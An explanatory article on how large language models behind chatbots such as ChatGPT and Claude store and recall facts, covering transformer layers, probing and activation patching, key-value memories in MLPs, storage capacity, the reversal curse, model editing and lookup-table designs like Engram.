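# How chatbots such as ChatGPT produce answers from stored information, and why the process is hard to interpret

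## What happens when a chatbot receives a question

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. In practice, the network is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Besides the model, a chatbot also includes the company's standing instructions, web search and some memory of earlier chats.

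Most current models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what goes on within such networks, names ChatGPT and Claude as examples. Other details of ChatGPT's internals are not public. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* covers the kinds of training data and the general idea of prediction, but does not give the network's design, size or number of layers. The detailed evidence therefore comes from open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, whose makers let anyone download every number in the network, and from Claude, which Anthropic's own researchers study. Even the open models differ, with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using different variants of the main components. So a finding about Llama is only a reasonable guess about ChatGPT until OpenAI or someone with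 access checks it.

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of France?"

### From text to vectors

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This question becomes about seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, though the exact split varies between models and a long or rare word may become several tokens. The product also adds tokens that the user didn't type. The company's instructions usually come before the question, and special markers show where the user's message ends and the reply should start.

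Every token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a large grid of numbers called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand entries long in a large model. The matrix works as a lookup table, with "France" matched to one row and "capital" to another. Each row gives the model a starting vector for the token, and no row contains an entry for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. In the classic design, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

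Turning words into lists of numbers, or vectors, is useful because directions among the vectors can carry meaning. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the result to the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference between the Madrid and Spain vectors behaves like a direction meaning "capital of". Researchers call a direction that stands for a recognisable concept a feature, and much of what they have found in chatbots concerns such features, though few are as tidy as the Madrid example.

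### Through the layers

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of Claude models, the stream at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and at the last layer one fixed multiplication turns it into a prediction of the next token. The processing that connects France to Paris happens between those two points.

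Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position up to and including it. It multiplies the query by each key and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the "values", and adds the result to the stream at the current position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the phrase "A scared, winged creature" to show why attention heads are needed. The model has to predict a plausible next word, presumably a verb, from the stream at "creature", but the embedding of "creature" alone contains nothing about fear or wings.

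Attention in these models lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the question about France, the word "capital" comes before "France", so the stream at "capital" never receives information about which country the user means. The model can combine "capital" with the country only at "France" or a later position, such as the question mark.

The second part of a layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. It multiplies the vector by one grid of weights, which usually produces a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (the original transformer set negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second grid to get back to the original length:

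MLP(h) = W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the vector in the stream, W₁ and W₂ are the grids, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is the non-linear function. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, attention brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP can then combine them into a stronger feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

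Attention heads move information between positions, and MLPs process it within each position. Barez and colleagues add that MLPs often retrieve facts. Beckmann (2026) points out in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* that attention heads can retrieve facts too, although in a typical transformer they have only about half as many parameters as the MLPs.

The whole layer comes down to two additions:

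h′ = h + Attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next h equals h plus the attention output plus the MLP output. The prime indicates that the MLP works on the stream after attention has added its output. GPT-J, an older open model, instead runs attention and the MLP in parallel. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range.

Each head and MLP adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the vector at the top of the stack is the starting vector plus everything they wrote. Ferrando and colleagues show that researchers can therefore split the score for a candidate token such as "Paris" into a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. These terms don't fully measure each component's importance, because a head with a tiny term may have supplied exactly the information a later MLP relied on,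 and that contribution appears in the MLP's term.

### From scores to a reply

To get the next token, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by another fixed grid, the unembedding matrix. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For the question about France, "Paris" should score high, and so should "The", since "The capital of France is Paris" is an equally good reply. The software converts the scores into probabilities and selects one token.

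The chatbot then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as working this way, one word at a time, and gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could reasonably continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the selection involves some chance, the same question can lead to different answers.

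Many current chatbots write out a stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The same loop produces this reasoning. The model generates tokens, the software appends them, and attention heads can draw on them in later rounds. Naming the capital of France hardly requires this, but it is useful for a long calculation because the model can put an intermediate result into the text and use it as input. Otherwise, the result would have to be kept as numbers inside the stack.

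### Weights and activations

Weights, also called parameters, are the entries in the grids. Training sets them, and they are the same for every user and question. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes a text, including the streams, the attention shares and the values inside the MLPs. A question about Italy uses the same weights as the question about France but produces different activations.

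Beckmann uses Michael Jordan to illustrate the difference between stored and active information. The weights always store the link between Jordan and basketball, but the feature for Jordan becomes active only when a text refers to him. Philosophers make a similar distinction between a belief someone holds all the time and one they are thinking about now. Whether "belief" is the right word for a network is a separate question, and Beckmann leaves a more careful comparison for future work.

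The weights do not change during a conversation. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who said that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same Claude 3 model file and that nothing altered the file afterwards. What users type can still affect the weights of a later model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. But correcting ChatGPT on Monday does not change the network that answers on Tuesday. If the correction comes up again on Tuesday, the product probably saved it and added it to the model's input.

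Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model starts with more or less random weights and predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. By the end of this stage, the model is good at continuing text but may not answer questions. For example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Spain?", as if continuing a list of quiz questions.

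Post-training adjusts those weights further, typically with example conversations and ratings of the model's replies, until the model reliably responds as an assistant. This changes the model's internal processing as well as its wording. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained model with the same model before post-training. It finds that after post-training, representations of the assistant's reactions to a message, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear while the model is still processing the user's text.

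Neither stage writes a list of facts. OpenAI calls its models "learning machines, not databases", which is fair as a description of the mechanism. A database of countries has a row for France and a column for capitals. A program returns what is in the cell where they meet, and anyone can open the file and check it. A model instead produces "Paris" by passing the activations for "capital" and "France" through weights that it also uses for many other answers, so there is no single entry to check.

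A network without a table of facts can still reproduce some passages of its training text word for word. This makes OpenAI's further claim, that its models keep no copies of that text, harder to accept without qualification. The same help article says the company removes duplicate content to reduce the risk of the models repeating training data, and that risk would not exist if training left behind only general patterns.

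### Three places the information can come from

The weights are one possible source of a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot answers "Paris" without using search or an earlier chat, the answer can only have come from the weights.

A chatbot draws on the conversation as well as its weights. If the user has written "I'm off to France next week" and then asks "What's the capital there?", the chatbot gets the country from the conversation and the city from its weights. The conversation also includes anything the user pastes in.

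ChatGPT may also search the web without being told to when a question would benefit from current information. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it typically rewrites the question before sending it to a search company. If a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results come in, send a narrower query about a particular compound. It can also use saved personal details, for example by turning a request for nearby restaurants into a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

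OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the personal sources ChatGPT can use, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches a user's history for context only when this is likely to improve the answer.

Text that the product fetches reaches the model in the same way as the question, as tokens that become vectors and pass through the layers. Information can therefore enter an answer by only two routes, the weights and the input. Fetched text is part of the input, though the product adds it rather than the user. The same fact can also be present in both the weights and the input. If a fetched web page gives Paris as the capital of France, and the weights already favour "Paris", a reader can't tell from the answer which one produced it.

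### Two tests of what is going on inside

A researcher can record every activation in an open-weight model as it processes the question about France and still not know what the numbers mean. Researchers rely largely on two tests to find out.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. To find out whether the stream at the question mark contains the country's continent, a researcher would collect activations from many questions about European and Asian countries, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply the activations by a set of learned numbers, add an offset and use the result to predict the answer. If the probe does well on the questions it was not trained on, the information is present in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

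A probe's success can be misleading, because the probe is itself a trained system and can learn the task on its own. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher gives the examples random labels and trains the probe again. If it does nearly as well on the random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for the same reason, and cite a 2025 result in which a sufficiently complex mapping could find a desired structure even in a network with random weights. Poor results are also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

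A deeper problem is that the stream can contain information the model doesn't use. The stream at the question mark may well encode that the sentence has six words, and a probe might detect this perfectly, but the word count has no bearing on the answer "Paris". Some of what a stream contains is left over from earlier processing, and no later layer uses it.

Activation patching tests for use. It replaces part of the activations in one run with those from another:

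1. Run the model on "What is the capital of Italy?" and save the activations at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run it on "What is the capital of France?" and, at the same layer and position, put the saved activations in place of the model's own.
3. Let the remaining layers run as normal and see how far the scores move from "Paris" towards "Rome".

If the answer changes, the replaced activations carried information that the model uses to pick the city. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which transplanting the output of a single MLP into another run changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

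Researchers often express the effect as a fraction of the difference between the two runs. In an invented example, the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is −8 in the France run, +8 in the Italy run and +4 after the patch. The patch has raised the result by 12 of the 16 points, or 75 per cent.

The two methods also work in combination. A linear probe picks out a direction in the stream, and a researcher can patch only the part of the activations that lies along it, or delete that part and see what goes wrong. With h for the activations and w for the probe's direction, the deletion is:

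new h = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model gets worse at the task, the information that the probe found was probably doing something.

Some patching experiments insert zeros or random noise instead of values from a second question. These can push the network into states that no real text would produce, so the effect may reflect the unusual values more than the component's role. A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because networks often have several routes to the same output, and later components sometimes compensate for one that an experimenter has disabled. So an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the researcher replaced, whereas a clear change from "Paris" to "Rome" is good evidence that it does.

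## How facts are stored in the model's weights

### How prediction leaves a fact behind

Facts end up in the weights because they help the model predict the next token. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.1 after "is". The training procedure computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then works backwards through the layers to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss.

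Training can store a fact in the model's weights or just the sentence that stated it. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) calls the first knowledge and the second memorisation. A model that has only memorised "Paris is the capital of France" may fail when the question is worded differently. Real models do both. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models reproduce more training text word for word, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it appears in the training data. Varied wording in the training data favours knowledge over memorisation, which helps the model answer rephrased questions.

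### The MLP as a key-value memory

The most influential account of where this knowledge goes comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took the ordinary MLP formula, left out the fixed offsets, and wrote it as a sum:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the vector arriving from the stream, kᵢ is the i-th row of the first grid of weights, vᵢ is the matching column of the second grid, and f is the non-linear function. Each row works as a key, and the matching column is its value. If x points in a similar direction to kᵢ, the product is large, and the MLP adds a large multiple of vᵢ to the stream. If x is unrelated to kᵢ, f makes the coefficient of vᵢ zero or close to it. Geva and colleagues call each key-value pair a memory.

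A toy MLP with two memories can hold two capitals. Let "France" arrive as x = (1, 0.2) and "Italy" as x = (0.2, 1). The two vectors overlap a little, as they would in a real model, because the countries turn up in similar sentences. Let the keys be k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), and let f turn negative numbers into zero. To keep the arithmetic short, let the values be scores for Paris, Rome and Madrid directly (in a real model, later layers do the conversion), with v₁ = (5, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 5, 0). For France:

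MLP(x) = 1 × (5, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5, 0) = (5, 1, 0)

The software converts the three scores into probabilities, and Paris gets about 98 per cent. For Italy, the scores are (1, 5, 0), and Rome gets the same probability.

The formula also shows how training writes to such a memory. If g is the direction in which the MLP's output should have moved, a training step changes each value vᵢ by an amount proportional to f(kᵢ · x) g. A sentence about France therefore changes v₁ five times as much as v₂, since their coefficients are 1 and 0.2, but the smaller change to v₂ also matters a good deal.

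Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

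The same experiments found that a layer combines many memories to produce its output, rather than using one memory per fact. A typical input activated 10 to 50 per cent of a layer's memories, or hundreds at a time. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single memory in it. So "key-value memory" describes the arithmetic well, but a search through the memories is unlikely to find a single one for France. Llama's MLPs differ slightly from the formula because they multiply each coefficient by a second product, called a "gate".

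### When facts arrive during training

To study how a language model learns facts, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers tested the model on sentences about these people that it had not seen in training.

The model learned in three phases. It first picked up which answers were common overall, such as which cities occur as birthplaces, and did so quickly. Its accuracy on individual people then stayed near zero for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to link people to their own attributes only after the plateau.

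The attention heads are still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau and imposed them on a new model throughout its training, and the new model had no plateau. They argue that until some head connects the position of the answer to the person's name, the error from a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the weights that process the name, so training cannot store the fact efficiently.

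In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested a full-sized open model, OLMo-7B, on 160 real facts, using 40 snapshots its makers had published from different stages of training. Accuracy on facts with a place or similar category as the answer, such as capitals, first reached 80 per cent after about 104 billion tokens. Facts with a person's name as the answer, such as film directors, took until about 293 billion. Both points come early in a training run of 2.7 trillion tokens. The right name was often among the model's top ten candidates well before it came first, so the remaining difficulty was largely in ranking them. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the delay to the training data containing far more prominent people than prominent places. The facts tested were about famous subjects, such as Canada and *The Godfather*, so the timings may not hold for obscure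 ones.

Adding facts after training is harder. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, and the researchers saw the same behaviour in an MLP with no attention, so the damage was probably in the key-value memories.

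The toy MLP breaks in the same way. Suppose "Spain" is represented as x = (0.5, 0.5). This input activates both memories equally, so training changes both values equally. Adding 5 to the Madrid score in each value changes the output for Spain to (2.5, 2.5, 5), which gives the correct answer. But the output for France becomes (5, 1, 6), so the MLP now answers "Madrid" for France instead of "Paris".

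### How many facts fit

Overlap between keys adds noise to each lookup, but it also lets these memories hold many more facts. The simplest version is a single square grid of d × d weights, built by adding up one key-value product for each fact. If the keys all had to be at right angles, the grid could hold only d facts. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d. When the model looks up one fact, each other fact adds noise of roughly 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d to the score of a wrong answer. These contributions have random signs, so N facts together produce noise of about √N/d. The correct answer scores about 1, so it stands out as long as N is well below d². With some margin for unusually large noise, a grid with d = 1,000 could therefore hold a number of facts approaching its million weights, compared with a thousand if the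 keys had to be at right angles. Researchers call this kind of overlapping storage superposition.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, both for such grids and for MLPs. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues state more exactly that storing F facts takes on the order of F log F parameters, because picking out one answer among F takes about log F bits. They also constructed MLPs that reach this rate, whereas other researchers had mostly examined trained MLPs.

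These proofs give the rate of growth but not how much a trained model actually stores per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* using invented biographies. Each birth date in their data was one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 equally likely possibilities, so each one carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16, bits of information. They added up what each model knew and found that it stored 2 bits per parameter, fairly consistently across network sizes and shapes. The models had seen each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

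Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token was worth 11 bits and each string 704. A model gives a high probability to a string it has memorised, and a compression program can use that probability to encode the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. As the training data grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

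The 2 and 3.6 figures come from experiments that measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) presents the second figure as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can produce from a name and an attribute across varied wordings, and can learn to use in answering questions. Morris and colleagues counted any trace of the training data, where there was nothing to generalise, in tiny models of at most 20 million parameters. It makes sense that raw storage comes out higher than usable knowledge.

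For a model with 8 billion parameters, such as the smaller Llama 3, the arithmetic is:

- at 2 bits per parameter, 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, which is enough for about a billion of those birth dates if the names cost nothing;
- at 3.6 bits per parameter, 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Even at the higher figure for storage capacity, the model can store only roughly one bit for every 520 tokens, so it must lose nearly all the detail in that text.

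Real models probably store far fewer useful facts than either ceiling allows. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text with one part of biographies, at 100 exposures per fact, the model's capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20. Starting the useful text with a special token, such as "wikipedia.org", cut the loss to a factor of two. Estimates for real knowledge also vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, is that storing the facts in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. I would not rely on either estimate for a commercial chatbot.

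### Common facts and rare ones

Training text mentions Paris constantly and most villages hardly ever. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured what this does to recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, down to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 open models with known sizes, they fitted the scores to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

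quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, and S is the number of published works on the topic, a proxy for how often the training data covers it. On a topic with a million works, the formula gives an 8-billion-parameter model a score of about 0.25 and a 405-billion-parameter model about 0.81. With only 100 works, the scores fall to 0.05 and 0.40. The coefficients also imply that making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as having 1,600 times more publications on the topic. Adding publications has a smaller effect because a new paper mostly adds new facts to know and repeats only some of the old ones.

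The curve has three parts. At the bottom, models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In the middle, models often recall a real paper but get the year or a co-author wrong. The share of references that were fully verified rose from 30 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 72 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter one. Near the top, models improve only slightly on well-covered topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

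Model size and topic frequency together explain 60 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.599), and size alone accounts for 42 percentage points. Much of the rest presumably reflects how each company trained its models, since two models of the same size could differ by as much as 0.23. The study is correlational and covers one rather unusual kind of fact, in English. One of its researchers co-founded the checking service, although the other four validated the service without him. Exposure experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who controlled the frequencies themselves, independently support the general pattern and also found that rarer facts take up less of the model's capacity.

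### Facts that work in one direction

A database that lists Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother can return either name when given the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Some of that gap could be because far more text discusses Tom Cruise than his mother. So the researchers also trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts of the form "A is B", always in that order. When given B and asked for A, the models did no better than if they had never seen the fact.

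The key-value account predicts this failure. Training on the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" strengthens memories whose keys respond to Tom Cruise and whose values favour his mother's name. It doesn't create a key for Mary Lee Pfeiffer with "Tom Cruise" as its value. The same models easily reverse the fact when the sentence is in the conversation, so the failure is specific to facts stored in the weights.

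More varied training data can fix much of the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, and the models then answered reversed questions far better. This supports the view that models store facts in one direction, since the fix amounts to storing each fact a second time in the other direction. It is hard to tell from outside how often today's chatbots still fail, because well-known facts appear in both orders in the training data and a chatbot with web search can look up the answer.

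### The dispute over location

If facts are stored in key-value memories, it should be possible to find one and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out to do this with an older model, GPT-2 XL, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They searched using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

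They then edited the weights there with a method called ROME. It treats the second grid of one MLP, W, as a memory in its own right, with the whole list of coefficients as the key k and the MLP's output as the value. To make k produce a new value v*, the simplest version of the edit is:

new W = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying the new grid by k gives exactly v*, and inputs at right angles to k give the same output as before. ROME adds a weighting that protects keys the model uses often. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL also changed its answers to related prompts, such as how to get to the tower. This seemed to confirm that tracing had located where the fact was stored.

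Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results predict where edits succeed. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. In GPT-J, they found almost no relation between the tracing effect and the success of edits. Many edits succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified, and which layer was edited predicted success much better than the tracing result for that fact.

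The finding weakens the argument from editing more than it weakens the argument from tracing. Every layer adds to the same stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh what another contributes. In the toy example, an edit could make a later layer add a large score for Rome whenever "France" appears. The model would then answer "Rome", even though the Paris memory was still in the weights, unchanged. A successful edit is evidence that a layer can control an answer, but it doesn't establish that the answer was stored there.

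There are other reasons to doubt that the MLPs are the only store. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLPs from some of their models, and with enough training these still stored close to 2 bits per parameter. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a one-layer transformer can keep its facts in the attention heads' value grids or in the MLP, and can trade one off against the other. Dugan and colleagues had to prevent this when they built a transformer whose facts they could replace by swapping the entire MLP. They removed the residual connections and froze parts of the attention heads so that facts would not collect there. When they changed a tenth of the facts, their method got about twice the editing score of ROME and its successors, though the network had only one layer.

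Hakimi and colleagues found that MLPs kept steadier roles than attention heads while OLMo-7B was learning its facts. MLPs are also the larger part of a typical layer. They probably hold most of the facts in an ordinary model, but the evidence doesn't support assigning a particular fact to a particular layer.

### Models with a separate table

Some recent models do part of this work outside the ordinary layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper argues that a standard transformer uses several early layers just to recognize a string of tokens as a familiar name, and that a lookup could do this with less computation.

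At each position, Engram takes the last two or three tokens (four in a later version) and feeds them to a hash function, a fixed formula that turns them into row numbers in very large tables. The rows contain vectors that the model learned in training. Since the hash uses only those tokens, the model also computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the retrieved vector matches the current stream. It multiplies the vector by the gate before adding the result to the stream. If the row is irrelevant or shared with another phrase, the gate can be close to 0, so that almost nothing is added.

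Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same total size and the same computation per token. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs and uses only a few for any one token. Moving 20 to 25 per cent of the spare parameters from those MLPs into tables gave the best results. Moving much more made the model worse, because a table can't replace computation that depends on context. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 3.4 points higher than the baseline on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks, perhaps because the early layers had less to reconstruct.

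DeepSeek has since used the design at scale, in a model with 196 billion Engram parameters (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what these parameters do by setting all the tables to zero. The model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, fell by 36.8 points from about 52. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Some of the loss may come from the zeroing itself, but a gentler change, compressing the table entries to about one bit per number, also lowered accuracy, by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the intact model answered Anthony Burgess, and the compressed one answered Ellen Gilchrist.

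Chen and colleagues also studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba's Qwen series that has similar tables. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether their models use such tables. Even where they exist, the tables are much harder to read and correct than a database. An engineer can compute which rows the model looks up for "Pianoplayers", but unrelated phrases may share those rows, and each row holds a list of learned numbers that only the rest of the network can turn into "Anthony Burgess".

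## How a single stored fact is recalled

To recall a fact, a model has to combine a subject and a relation from the text and produce the matching attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the attribute is Apple. The model needs both the subject and the relation to pick out Apple because its weights also hold other facts about Beats Music and the names of many other owners.

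### The three-stage account

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used this sentence to describe recall in three stages:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the stream at the last token of its name, "Music". Researchers call this enrichment.
2. Information about the relation moves to the final position, "by".
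3. In higher layers, attention heads at "by" read the stream at "Music" and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

"Music" comes before "is owned by", so in the first stage the model has to load facts about the company without any information about which one is needed.

Geva and colleagues tested the account on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 sentences for each that the model completed correctly. Their main method was attention knockout, which interferes with the step that turns a head's scores into attention weights:

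weight of position c = exp(score of c) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

Setting an attention score to minus infinity makes the corresponding weight exactly zero, so the head takes information only from the other positions. The researchers used this to stop the final position from taking information from the subject. They blocked every head in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information might otherwise reach the final position through a nearby layer. They repeated the test on different groups of layers, from early to late in the model.

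Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in lower layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

The researchers examined the subject's stream by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had already reached its last layer, and looking at the 50 top-scoring tokens. This gives only an approximation in middle layers, because the vectors there are not yet in their final form. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of a subject's top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Zeroing the output of early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing attention reduced it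 by less than 30 per cent.

For the third stage, the researchers checked whether the top token in an attention layer's output at the final position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of sentences, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. In these cases, the attribute had ranked only about 1,000th on average when read from the subject's stream, so the attention heads were selecting it from among many higher-ranked tokens. Some heads also stored facts themselves. In 30 per cent of GPT-2's extractions and 39 per cent of GPT-J's, the weights of at least one head already linked the subject to the attribute.

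That leaves nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers without any single attention layer that put the answer first.

### Adding up partial answers

A model can give the right answer even if none of its components does. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in an open model called Pythia-2.8b. They split the score for each candidate token into contributions from individual components, and split each attention head's contribution again according to which words the head had read. They found four mechanisms:

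- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLPs at the final position raise many countries by similar amounts, with no special preference for the right one.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how four such contributions can add up to a confident answer.

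| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total logit | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The subject heads alone would produce "Rome", and the relation heads alone would produce "Spain". The MLPs can't distinguish Italy from Spain, and the mixed heads alone would give Italy only 51 per cent. With all four combined, Italy gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³·⁵ + e³·⁵), or about 86 per cent. Italy scores highest because it fits both the subject and the relation, while Rome fits only the subject and Spain only the relation.

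Subject heads often contribute irrelevant facts. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" when the sentence to complete is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It does little harm as long as the other components don't support the same wrong answer. The researchers speculate that models use several simple calculations because these can run in parallel, which takes fewer successive steps than one exact lookup.

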